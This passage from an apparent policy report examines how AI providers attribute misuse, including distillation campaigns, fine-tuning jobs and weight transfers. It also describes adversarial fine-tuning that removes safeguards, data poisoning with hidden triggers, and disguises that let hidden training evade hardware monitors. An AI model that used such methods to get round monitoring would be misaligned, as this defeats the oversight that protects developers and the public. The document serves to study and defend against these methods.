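Even a genuine match identifies an employee, not necessarily an employer, because engineers sometimes use tools their company has banned. In these campaigns, the volume of traffic makes the company's involvement more likely, since few employees could pay for millions of requests or would have any use for them outside their company's training programme. Anthropic refers to "operators affiliated with" Alibaba, which leaves open who approved the work.

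"Infrastructure indicators" presumably means things like shared servers, software and configurations. These are good evidence of who runs a proxy network but weaker evidence of who its customers are. Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In February it described a network of more than 20,000 accounts that mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. An investigator who attributed all the traffic on such a network to one company would get much of it wrong.

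An investigator has to look at individual requests to separate the customers of a shared network. Anthropic says Alibaba's system added the same instruction to each request, telling Claude to write out its reasoning. An investigator can use an instruction like that to group requests from the same system, whichever account sent them. But the instruction doesn't show who owns the system, and another company could copy the wording.

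Timing gave some support to the case against MiniMax. Anthropic found that the campaign's dates fitted MiniMax's public product plans, which is useful evidence because an unrelated customer would have no reason to follow that schedule. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is much less informative, since many ordinary customers also want the latest model.

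Corroboration from partners could be the best evidence if another provider identified the same company from its own records before hearing Anthropic's conclusion. But Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. A partner that finds an address from Anthropic's list in its own logs confirms that the address was active there too, without independently confirming who was using it. Anthropic doesn't say which kind of corroboration it received.

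The September report seems to rest more on the content of requests. Anthropic says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software, and that Zhipu employees switched to other models "expressly because they assessed the safeguards were weaker". Anthropic is unlikely to have learned this from addresses and token counts. People who ask a model for help with their work often describe their employer's projects, but a provider can use those descriptions only if it has kept the text and someone reads it.

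### What outsiders can check

Anthropic's February post includes an approximate version of one prompt, the totals, and a short description of the evidence for each company, but no logs, network addresses or account names. The September report gives much more detail about methods, but still no technical indicators for the distillation campaigns. It does include them for other cases. For a fraudulent dating-app network, for example, it lists domain names, a network address and the names of mobile apps, all of which other security teams can look for in their own records.

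The difference has reasonable explanations. Publishing the field that exposed a researcher would teach copiers to change it, and publishing addresses on a shared network could implicate unrelated customers. Anthropic says it shared its February indicators with other developers, cloud providers and relevant authorities, so officials may have been able to test the claims. But the public mostly has to trust the company, which has a commercial interest in the outcome and argues in the same post that the attacks strengthen the case for export controls.

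The allegation that Moonshot was serving Claude's answers under the name of its own model was easier to test from outside. A customer could have compared the answers with the behaviour of the genuine model, much as the *KBF* audit did for resold services. The test would only work while the forwarding was going on, and it could miss forwarding that affected only some requests.

The reports cited here contain no rival explanation from the accused companies to weigh against Anthropic's. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment on the June letter, according to Euronext, and neither did Z.ai in October, according to The Straits Times. The Hacker News' article on the February disclosure includes no response from DeepSeek, Moonshot or MiniMax. Companies stay silent for many reasons, including legal advice, so the lack of a response is not evidence that the accusations are true.

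### Why most flags can be wrong

To trace a campaign, a provider must first find the accounts involved. When these accounts are rare, even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 are fraudulent, and a test that flags 95% of fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. These figures are invented, though the number of fraudulent accounts is close to Anthropic's. The test flags 23,750 fraudulent accounts and 99,750 honest ones, so only about one in five of its 123,500 flags is right.

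A second signal can greatly increase the share of flags that are right. Suppose the first test checks network addresses, the second checks payment cards with the same error rates, and the provider acts only when both flag an account. If the errors are independent, an honest account has a 1% chance of failing each test and a 0.01% chance of failing both. Fewer than 1,000 honest accounts are then flagged, and about 96% of the flags are right. However, the provider misses slightly more of the fraudulent accounts.

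This improvement depends on the two tests' false positives being independent. Many honest customers are cautious enough to connect through a privacy service and also pay with a virtual card, which can make them fail both tests. If half of the honest accounts that fail the first test also fail the second, 49,875 honest accounts are still flagged, and fewer than a third of the flags are correct.

| Rule for flagging an account | Fraudulent accounts flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
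|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 23,750 | 99,750 | 19% |
| Both tests, independent errors | About 22,560 | About 1,000 | 96% |
| Both tests, half of the false alarms shared | About 22,560 | 49,875 | 31% |

Anthropic claims a false-positive rate below 0.1% for the system that blocks attempts to extract reasoning. In the example, one test with a false-positive rate of 0.1% per account would flag 9,975 honest accounts, and about 70% of all its flags would be correct. But Anthropic's rate probably applies to requests, not accounts. At 0.1% per request, with independent errors, an honest customer who sends 1,000 requests has about a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, so a single blocked request is poor evidence against an account.

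Since 24 September, according to KultureGeek, Anthropic has charged for some requests that its filters block before Claude answers. The charge discourages copiers from testing the filters repeatedly, but legitimate customers may also have to pay it when a filter blocks their request by mistake.

The provider's response to a flag should depend on how often flags are right. An automatic ban based on the first test alone would cut off almost 100,000 honest customers. When Anthropic detects signs of unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country, it can instead require users to verify their identity, and it bans those who fail. This is milder than an immediate ban but still burdens people who have done nothing wrong. If a government treated the same list of flags as a list of suspects, about four out of five suspects would be innocent.

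### From the account to the owner

Tracing a campaign can require finding out which accounts took part, who paid for them, which organisation used them and who ultimately owns that organisation. An error at one step can make the later findings wrong. Suppose an investigator has a 95% chance of identifying the right accounts, 90% for the payer, 85% for the organisation and 90% for the owner, each assuming that the earlier findings are correct. The chance that all four are right is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.90, or about 65%.

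Investigators don't always have to follow this order. In several cases, Anthropic seems to have largely skipped identifying the payer, because metadata or content led it directly to a company's staff. That was probably essential, because so many payment details were false or stolen. When two kinds of evidence, such as a payment record and a researcher's name, point to the same company, an error in one matters much less.

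Stolen API keys can mislead investigators from the start, because even accurate account and billing records name the customer whose key was stolen, not the person using it. In a lawsuit that it expanded in February 2025, Microsoft accused a group it calls Storm-2139 of using customers' exposed credentials to enter AI services, including Azure OpenAI. The group then sold access to other people, some of whom produced sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft eventually named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had some help from outside the logs. After it seized a website the group relied on, suspected members began blaming one another, including in emails to Microsoft's lawyers.

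Anthropic describes a similar problem in its September report. Criminals it suspects of links to the ShinyHunters extortion group stole API keys from companies they had broken into, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An investigator who relied only on the name on the account would have accused one victim of attacking the others. The key's owner could help by checking its own logs, if it kept any, to see whether its software had sent the requests.

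The next step, linking the payer to an organisation, is harder when the payer is a reseller. Anthropic investigated one account after someone used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The account belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them had drafted the application in about an hour.

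The final step is to establish who owns the service. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose its parent. The published evidence is that the service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none from MiniMax or other Chinese companies. This is suggestive at best, because a reseller serving customers in China would have a commercial reason to sell only the models they can't easily buy, and no reason to sell MiniMax's. Anthropic may have better evidence, such as company records or shared staff, but it hasn't published any.

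Ownership can also matter when a customer gives its real name. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. Both suppliers confirmed this, as Constantin notes in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (2026). The Pentagon lists the three parent companies as linked to China's military, a label that Alibaba is challenging in court. *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units* (Free Press Journal, 2026) explains that the sales were still legal because US rules did not broadly cover the foreign subsidiaries of listed companies.

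The suppliers disagree about how much a customer's ownership should affect its access. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*, OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but allows some Chinese-owned companies to use its tools where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it told the Financial Times. But it suspended API users affiliated with Alibaba after detecting possible distillation. Google allows use in Singapore and Hong Kong but prohibits distillation. Anthropic refuses to serve Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries.

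OpenAI's policy relies on detecting misuse after a customer has access, as apparently happened in Alibaba's case. Anthropic's policy requires it to establish who owns a customer before providing service, but the campaigns it disclosed suggest that a determined company can get around this by using someone else's account. An ownership rule would probably work best on companies that give their real names, like the Singapore subsidiaries. The suppliers already knew who those companies were, so whether a government should exclude them is a policy question.

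## What a fine-tuning job reveals

A fine-tuning job leaves more evidence than an ordinary request, but who holds that evidence depends on where the customer runs the job. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on one billion tokens of text. It can upload the text to a managed service or download an openly published model and train it on rented chips.

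### The same job on two services

On the managed service, the provider knows which base model and settings the customer chose. It also gives the tuned model an identifier, which the customer must include in every later request to that model. So if the provider still has the records, it can trace a harmful answer to the tuned model that produced it, the job that created the model, the training file, and the account that uploaded the file.

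A company that rents out chips sees much less. Besides the records described earlier, some providers measure how busy each chip's cores and memory are, according to Heim and colleagues. These measurements help show what kind of work the chip is doing, but they don't include the customer's code or data.

| Evidence | Managed service | Open weights on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Account and payment details | Account and payment details |
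| Base model and settings | Yes | Normally no |
| Training file | Yes | Normally no |
| Size of the job | Tokens processed | Chips, hours, power and network traffic |
| Finished model | Identifier and a stored copy | Normally no |
| Later use | Every call to the model | Nothing once the customer moves the model elsewhere |

Managed services don't offer every model for fine-tuning. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) used OpenAI's service to tune GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and cites Anthropic's 2024 announcement that customers could tune Claude 3 Haiku on Bedrock. None of these models is still at the frontier. Providers can change what they offer, so an investigator should check which models customers could fine-tune on the date of the job.

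The paper lists the defences in use at the time: filters on the training file, safety tests of the tuned model and monitoring of its later use. These check the job rather than the customer, so an investigator trying to identify the customer probably has to rely on the provider's ordinary account checks, which Ansari found fall short of full KYC.

### Telling training from other work

A company that rents out chips can learn something about a job from how the hardware behaves. Running a trained model, known as inference, requires only a forward pass, in which the chip calculates an output from an input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, and then updates the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text.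 A customer can spread this extra work over a longer period but can't avoid it.

Heim and colleagues describe further signs of frontier-scale training, including tens of thousands of chips in steady use, regular traffic patterns between machines, and little traffic with the outside world. They propose that a provider first list the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model, then ask the customers using them what they are doing and check the answers with a classifier. By design, this approach excludes most customers, including almost everyone who fine-tunes. They rate classification as likely to work for large pre-training runs (a model's original training) and large-scale inference, but don't make the same claim for fine-tuning.

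More recent experiments suggest that providers can detect small training jobs too. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine signals once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip. Their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. They also tested the classifier on 20 families of disguise. Its accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises that weren't in its training data, excluding the hardest group. Accuracy was 43–87% on that group, which was designed by people who could study an earlier version of the classifier.

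Chip software reports these signals, so whoever controls the machine could falsify them. A cloud customer normally can't, because the provider controls the underlying system. The method is therefore better suited to a provider monitoring its customers than to a government monitoring a provider it doesn't trust.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single chip. They recorded 17 open models during inference and three kinds of training, including full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small set of added weights. Using five seconds of current measurements, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it hadn't seen. Of four ways to disguise training, the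 hardest to detect cut the detection rate to 48–88%, but an extra rule raised it to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69% compared with full fine-tuning.

A monitor can also detect hidden training without examples of it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes one that compares a chip's activity with a recording of permitted work and flags anything that looks different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, the test used one chip and a model about 400 times smaller than the one in the example. An operator who corrupts the recording of permitted work can also make the monitor miss training without any sign that it is failing.

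A power meter for a whole data centre is easier to install but is unlikely to find a small job. Using simulated data, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*) detected at least 96% of large training runs at a 1% false-alarm rate when the operator did not try to hide them. The simulation included four small fine-tuning jobs, which shared 5% of peak power, whether or not a large run was present, so the method treats fine-tuning as background noise.

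None of these tests tried to separate fine-tuning from pre-training. Both involve the same forward pass, backward pass and update, so a provider would probably have to infer the difference from the size of the job. Even a correct label is weak evidence of misuse, because training a model is usually legal and many customers do it. The label also doesn't show which model the customer started from or what the model learned.

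### Counting the computation

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute accounting" for estimating how much computation a customer has used. In the simplest version, the provider multiplies the number of chips by the hours of use, each chip's maximum speed and the share of that speed the customer probably achieved. Billing records supply the first two figures. A more precise version uses measurements of chip activity, memory traffic or power. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models (2025) describe one method based on hardware and another based on the model's architecture.

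The second method gives the size of the example job. A forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass takes about four, for a total of six:

6 × 70 billion parameters × 1 billion tokens = 4.2 × 10^20 operations

LoRA would need about a third fewer, because it doesn't calculate changes to the original weights.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, might perform 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice. At that speed, the job would take one chip 1.05 million seconds, or about 290 hours. The customer would need more than one chip, because the weights alone take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. Sixteen chips working at the same efficiency would finish in about 18 hours. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the bill would be less than $900.

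The provider has to work backwards from that bill. It knows that the customer used 16 chips for 18 hours, which suggests about 4.2 × 10^20 operations. But this total would also fit a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 10 billion tokens, or the 70-billion-parameter model processing 3 billion tokens without training. A classifier could probably rule out the last possibility, but it couldn't identify which model the customer was training.

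### Why compute thresholds miss fine-tuning

A 2023 US executive order, rescinded in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. The example job is about 240,000 times smaller. At the speed assumed above, reaching the threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), Egan and Heim proposed that providers track each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a threshold. Even a warning set at 0.1% would trigger only at about 69,000 chip-hours, more than 200 times what the example job uses.

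Thresholds like this make sense for pre-training because, as Heim and colleagues argue, new capabilities are likely to appear first in models trained with large amounts of computation. But fine-tuning starts with a model that already has most of its capabilities, and a small job can remove the safeguards that limit their use. Egler and colleagues cite research in which ten training examples made a model answer harmful questions. If those examples came to 30,000 tokens, including repetitions, training a 70-billion-parameter model on them would take about half a minute of H100 time. A threshold low enough to catch this job would also catch almost every other training job.

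Under the EU AI Act, a company that modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's legal duties only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this level. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is one third of 10^25 operations for models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, and one third of 10^23 for others.

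Suppose the developer originally trained the example model on 15 trillion tokens, which would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

| Threshold | Operations | Compared with the example job | Tokens needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former US reporting threshold | 10^26 | About 240,000 times larger | 238 trillion |
| EU, one third of the original compute | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5,000 times larger | 5 trillion |
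| EU fallback, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | About 7,900 times larger | 7.9 trillion |
| EU fallback, other models | 3.3 × 10^22 | About 79 times larger | 79 billion |

For full fine-tuning, the number of parameters cancels out, so the EU test effectively depends on whether the company trained on more than a third as much text as the original developer. Few companies have anywhere near that much text of their own. Under the fallback, a company in this example that can't estimate the original compute faces a limit 63 times lower than one that can, assuming the model doesn't count as a systemic risk.

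The EU test determines who has a provider's duties, but it doesn't itself require a company that rents out chips to report who ran the job.

### Confidential computing and split jobs

Customers can further limit what a provider sees by using confidential computing, which runs code in a protected environment that the provider can't inspect. The provider still supplies the electricity and bills for the time, so it can estimate the amount of computation. But it can't read the training file, and Heim and colleagues suggest that this could prevent governments from forcing the provider to hand over sensitive data.

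The same technology could also help regulators by letting customers prove, without disclosing anything else, that they had or had not used a particular dataset. When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, nobody had fully tested these techniques in commercial use. A customer with something to hide is unlikely to volunteer such a proof, so a government would probably have to require it.

When a customer splits a job between providers, each has only part of the record. Heim and colleagues think a provider can fairly easily detect a large training run spread across its own data centres, but that linking the parts is much harder when different companies host them. They argue that a threshold slightly above the size of existing training runs would help. The next generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computation, so a customer would have to split the run among more than ten providers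 to stay below the threshold.

That argument is weaker if the parts of a run can work almost independently. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes methods that let distant groups of chips train one model with little communication. In one run over the internet, the groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes, so there was less evidence in their traffic that they were working together. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends using financial and procurement records instead, since a run of 10^26 operations requires purchases large enough to attract notice.

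These problems matter much less for fine-tuning. A job that costs under $900 doesn't stand out in procurement records, and the customer doesn't need to split it to stay below a threshold.

### Auditing the job itself

A managed service can check a fine-tuning job by examining its contents. Egler and colleagues built an "auditing agent" by giving Claude Sonnet 4 tools to investigate a job before the customer could use the tuned model. The agent could read and summarise the training file, question the base and tuned models, and write code. It could also test the tuned model on 330 harmful prompts, adapting them to any code words or triggers it found in the file. It then gave the job a risk score from 0 to 10.

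The researchers tested the agent on eight models fine-tuned with known attacks and five fine-tuned on benign data, auditing each 20 times. Ordinary content filters missed the attacks because each training example looked harmless on its own. With all its tools and a cut-off that gave a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks. The 1% figure comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of only five benign models, so the true false-alarm rate could be several times higher. In another version, a second agent reviewed ten separate audits before giving a final score, and it detected 49.4% of the attacks with no false alarms.

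The training file was the most useful single source of evidence. At a 1% false-alarm rate, an agent that could only read the file detected 23.1% of attacks, while one that could only query the models detected 1.4%. A provider that deletes training files soon after each job will probably find later investigations much harder. A company that rents out chips normally has neither the file nor the finished model, so it can't run this kind of audit.

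Malicious jobs are probably rare, so most alarms could be false, as with flagged accounts. Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are malicious, and the agent performs as well as it did in the test. It would catch about 11 of the malicious jobs and flag about 100 benign ones, so about one alarm in ten would be for a malicious job.

Some of the study's false alarms were reasonable. A model tuned on Kashmiri text occasionally failed to refuse harmful requests, although nobody had intended to weaken its safeguards. A provider might be right to block such a model, but its behaviour is weak evidence of the customer's motives.

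### From a harmful job to its owner

The auditing agent didn't receive the customer's name, payment details or network address. When it finds a harmful job, the provider knows which account to investigate but still has to find out who controls it. Stolen keys and resellers cause the same problems here as they do for ordinary requests.

The account holder may also be a victim of poisoned training data, which teaches a model to respond to a certain kind of request, such as a request for Python code, in a way the attacker has chosen. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tests a method for finding such data, and in one test the method raised no false alarms on comparable clean models. But even a perfect detector wouldn't show who poisoned the data. A company could download a poisoned dataset and fine-tune a model on it in good faith, and the provider might have no record of the person who created the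 dataset.

A managed fine-tuning job can be easier to attribute than a single request. Companies often fine-tune models on their own documents, which may contain names, products or correspondence that identify them. The customer also has to return to the same service to use the tuned model, and each visit adds a time, network address and key to the record. Someone who fine-tunes a model through a stolen account risks losing the model when the account's owner notices, so stolen accounts are probably less useful for fine-tuning than for single requests.

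A customer who rents chips can take the finished model and close the account. The provider keeps the customer's name, payment details and network addresses, but it has little reason to check them closely for an order this small. It can show that the account rented 16 chips for 18 hours, and perhaps that the chips were used to train a model. If the customer's details are false, an investigator will need evidence from elsewhere to identify them, such as from the bank that issued the card or the place where the model later appears.

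## Recording the transfer of model weights

Anyone with a model's weights can run it without a provider, so the best evidence of who has the model may be a record of the transfer of its weights. US export regulations included a control on such transfers for 22 months, but nobody enforced it.

### What the US control covered

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mostly restricted exports of chips. It also aimed to ensure that the weights of the most advanced US models left the country only under "stringent security conditions". The bureau gave these weights their own Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), 4E091, in its list of controlled items.

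The entry covered the parameters of a model trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to JD Supra. Later fine-tuning counted towards the total. Mondaq lists three exemptions:

- Published weights were exempt, which covered many open models, depending on the terms of their licences.
- A closed model built on published weights was exempt if the extra training used no more than 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The lower of these possible limits is still about 24,000 times the size of the fine-tuning job in the previous section.
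- A closed model was exempt if its training used fewer operations than it would take to train a model as capable as the best published one.

The last exemption meant the threshold could "float upwards" as open models improved, in the words of ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. A developer could classify its own model or ask BIS to do so. In January 2025, BIS believed that no existing model met the test. If the rule had been in force in 2026, with open models only months behind the frontier, it would probably have covered only fairly recent closed models.

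Exporting covered weights to any country required a licence or an exception. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy of the regulatory text, sets out a presumption of denial for recipients headquartered outside the United States and 18 listed allies and partners. Foreign citizens permanently employed by companies based in these 19 places could work with the weights without a licence. The rule also applied to weights produced abroad on controlled US chips, including fine-tuned versions and quantized ones (stored with fewer bits per weight).

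### The records it would have required

The rule didn't require companies to log weight transfers. But a company applying for a licence would have had to identify the recipient and the intended use, and export regulations generally require exporters to keep their records for five years.

"Validated end users", the data-centre operators that BIS approved in advance, had more detailed duties. They had to log usage, including use of fine-tuning tools and outside companies' APIs, and keep their compliance records for five years. They also had to store covered weights on dedicated devices and monitor how much data left through each interface. An exception let companies from listed countries store weights elsewhere, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, if the facility met the same storage and usage-logging conditions.

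The rule was stricter about recording chips. Validated operators had to report their chips twice a year, maintain a chain of custody during shipping and report any theft in transit within 30 days. It required no similar inventory of weights. Even with full enforcement, BIS could have known how many chips an approved data centre had without knowing how many copies of a model were stored there.

The rule also directed cloud providers to treat some training jobs as a warning sign. If a customer from outside the listed countries was training a covered model on rented chips, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

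### Why the government dropped it

The Commerce Department abandoned the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. It said the requirements "would have stifled American innovation" and burdened companies, according to ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets*. AI chip designers Nvidia and AMD had argued that the restrictions could push some countries towards Chinese suppliers. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) adds that BIS worried about tensions with trading partners that the rule had given "second-tier" status.

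These objections were mainly about chips and the ranking of countries. The control on weights seems to have been dropped because it was part of the same rule, not because anyone had found it unworkable.

The rule then remained in the regulations for another 18 months. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to apply it in the meantime. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS formally removed ECCN 4E091 on 19 November 2026, in a rule mainly about remote access to chips. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), the new rule states that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The AI Diffusion Rule's requirements are therefore a useful example of what a government might ask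 for, but there is no evidence of how well they would have worked.

### Traces of a copy

Weights are stored as ordinary files, usually many of them, so copying a model leaves much the same traces as copying any large dataset. The table shows which of these traces the three largest clouds record by default, according to their documentation.

| Event | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
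| Someone reads or copies a stored file | Off | Off | Off |
| Someone sets up automatic replication to another account or region | On | On | On |
| Someone uses an encryption key to unlock a file | On, for keys in AWS's key management service | Off | Off |
| Data crosses the customer's virtual network | Off | Off | Off |

The default logs record changes to settings more reliably than movements of data. If an employee sets up replication to another company's account, all three clouds record the change and who made it, but they may not record the employee downloading the files unless the customer had already turned on the right log. Leaving that log off is reasonable for most customers, because a busy storage system handles a huge number of reads and logging them costs money. A developer whose weights are worth billions of dollars should turn it on.

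AWS's log of key use can partly fill the gap. If the developer encrypts its weights with a key in AWS's key management service, the log shows which account sent requests to decrypt them and when. But AWS also offers a cost-saving setting that reduces the number of these requests, so one entry can cover many files.

Network records, often called flow logs, show the addresses at each end of a connection, the time and the number of bytes transferred. They don't show the content, but a terabyte sent to an unfamiliar address deserves attention whatever it contains. Flow logs can also reveal when someone copies the weights from a server that has already loaded them, which may not produce a new storage event.

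A server normally reads all of a model's weights when it starts, so a developer with thousands of servers will see many legitimate full reads. Investigators therefore usually learn more from who read the weights and where they were sent than from the read itself.

### Stopping a transfer in time

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries 10 billion bits a second (10 Gbit/s) can transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

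AWS says its CloudTrail logs typically arrive about five minutes after an event. By then, more than a third of the model could have been copied, and someone still has to notice the entry and decide what to do. A record can therefore help prevent a theft only if it triggers a check before the transfer ends; otherwise, it can only help investigators afterwards.

Slowing the connection gives defenders much more time:

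| Outbound speed | Time to transfer one terabyte | Share gone after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbit/s | 80 seconds | All of it |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes | 38% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 0.4% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9 days | 0.04% |
| 0.5 Mbit/s | 6 months | 0.002% |

A model's answers are far smaller than its weights, so a developer can set fairly strict limits on outbound data without disrupting its service. An answer written at 50 tokens a second uses about 200 bytes a second. Ignoring overheads, a 10 Mbit/s connection could carry about 6,000 such answers at once. Limits are harder to set for models that produce images or video.

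The research organisation RAND popularised this approach in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues. The report recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, letting fewer people access the weights, and restricting how much data can leave those systems. Centralising the copies also makes the records more useful, because an unexpected copy is easier to spot when there are few legitimate ones.

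The AI Diffusion Rule similarly required validated operators to limit each interface to the output rate it legitimately needed. If the weights could leave through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict access to a narrow, carefully secured API. For the model in the example, the threshold is about 0.5 Mbit/s, or roughly 300 simultaneous text answers. Almost any commercial service would exceed this, so the condition would have applied to nearly every interface that customers used.

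Developers have since reported adopting some of these measures. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stronger security for Claude Opus 4, it said that it required two people to authorise access to weights and had set preliminary limits on outbound bandwidth. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had adopted a policy of blocking outbound internet connections unless someone had explicitly approved them. Outsiders can't tell from these descriptions how low the limits are or how often staff make exceptions.

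Developers still need fast connections to send new models to other data centres. A sensible arrangement would block large outbound transfers by default and open a fast route only to an approved destination, for a limited time. The transfer record would then have to exist before the transfer could start.

### A minimal transfer record

The invented record below covers a developer placing a model with a cloud provider.

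| Field | Invented entry | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Northmoor AI, storage account 5501 | The sender's cloud provider |
| Recipient | Calder Cloud, storage account 7714; parent company in Canada | The recipient's bank or a company register |
| File hash | 9c41…e07b, covering 256 files and one terabyte | Anyone with the files |
| Purpose | Hosting the model for API customers in Europe | Only partly, from the contract and later use |
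| Authorisation | Two named officers, 12 November 2026, 08:40 UTC; licence number if needed | The sender's approval system and the licensing agency |
| Later copies | Frankfurt, 13 November; Dublin, 15 November | Mostly the recipient |

The sender produces a single hash for 256 files by hashing each one and then hashing the list of results. The recipient repeats the calculation after the transfer. If the final hashes differ, the two sides can compare their lists to find the damaged or altered file.

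Each later copy should have its own record that refers to the record of the copy it came from. Together, the records would form a tree of the model's authorised copies. But the sender may be unable to see copies that the recipient makes, and a dishonest recipient could leave some unrecorded. An auditor could look for unrecorded copies by comparing the tree with the recipient's storage and network logs.

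A register of such records would be far smaller than a log of API calls and would contain no customers' prompts, so the privacy objections to it are weaker. It would be a security risk, though, because a thief could use it to find every copy of the weights. A regulator could reduce this risk by holding only hashes of the records and asking for the full entries when it needed them.

### Why hashes stop matching

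A matching hash is strong evidence that two files are identical. A good hash function gives a completely different result if even one bit changes, so two related models can have different hashes.

Quantization is a common way to change all the files while leaving the model almost the same. Suppose three weights are 0.52, −0.13 and 0.98. To store each in one byte, a program can divide them by 0.98/127 and round the results to 67, −17 and 127. When the program converts these numbers back, it gets about 0.517, −0.131 and 0.98. No weight has changed by more than 0.003, and the model will probably behave much as before, but the hash is different because the stored bytes are different.

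Someone can also change the hash without changing any weights, by splitting the files differently, compressing them or converting them to another format. An investigator can avoid this problem by extracting the numbers and hashing them in a standard order. That won't work after full fine-tuning, which changes the numbers. If the customer instead uses LoRA and keeps the small set of added weights in a separate file, the original files don't change and their hashes still match.

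An investigator can recognise an altered copy by comparing its weights with the original's. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so the copy's weights will be much closer to the original's than a separately trained model's would be. This comparison requires both sets of weights. If the suspect model is available only through an API, the investigator has to compare the models' behaviour instead. Similar behaviour is weaker evidence because one model can learn to imitate another through distillation.

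If a developer gives identical files to five companies and one copy leaks, a matching hash shows which model leaked but not which company's copy it was. The developer could instead give each company a version with its own hidden mark, designed to survive small changes.

In January 2024, an unfamiliar model appeared online, and Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantized and watermarked version of one of Mistral's older models. He didn't say whether the watermark had helped to identify the source. A hash of Mistral's original files would not have matched the quantized copy.

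### Placement, theft and open release

Records work best when a developer places weights with a cloud provider, because the two companies know each other's identity, have a contract, and don't have much reason to hide the transfer. The main weakness is in tracking the weights afterwards. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, the developer has to rely on AWS for a record of later copies. The rule's licensing system would have suited this kind of transfer fairly well. It left validated data centres free to sell API access to the models they hosted. Whether API access can count as an export became a separate dispute in 2026.

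Someone who steals model weights won't fill in a transfer record. As with stolen API keys, accurate storage and network logs can point to the wrong person, such as an employee whose password the thief stole or the owner of another hacked computer. Transfer records still help because a large transfer with no matching authorisation is a clear reason to intervene.

A developer that openly releases a model's weights gives up control over who receives them. The AI Diffusion Rule exempted intentional publication, so it wouldn't have required any record of recipients. Its definition of "published" could even have discouraged developers from tracking recipients, because weights counted as published only if the public could pass them on without restriction. A developer that prohibited recipients from sharing their copies might have lost the exemption.

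Sites that host open models keep some download records. Hugging Face, the best-known, lets developers require users to log in and share their username and email address before downloading a model. For models without this requirement, the site may have only the network address and time of each download. One company's automated systems may also download the same model hundreds of times, so download counts don't measure the number of users.

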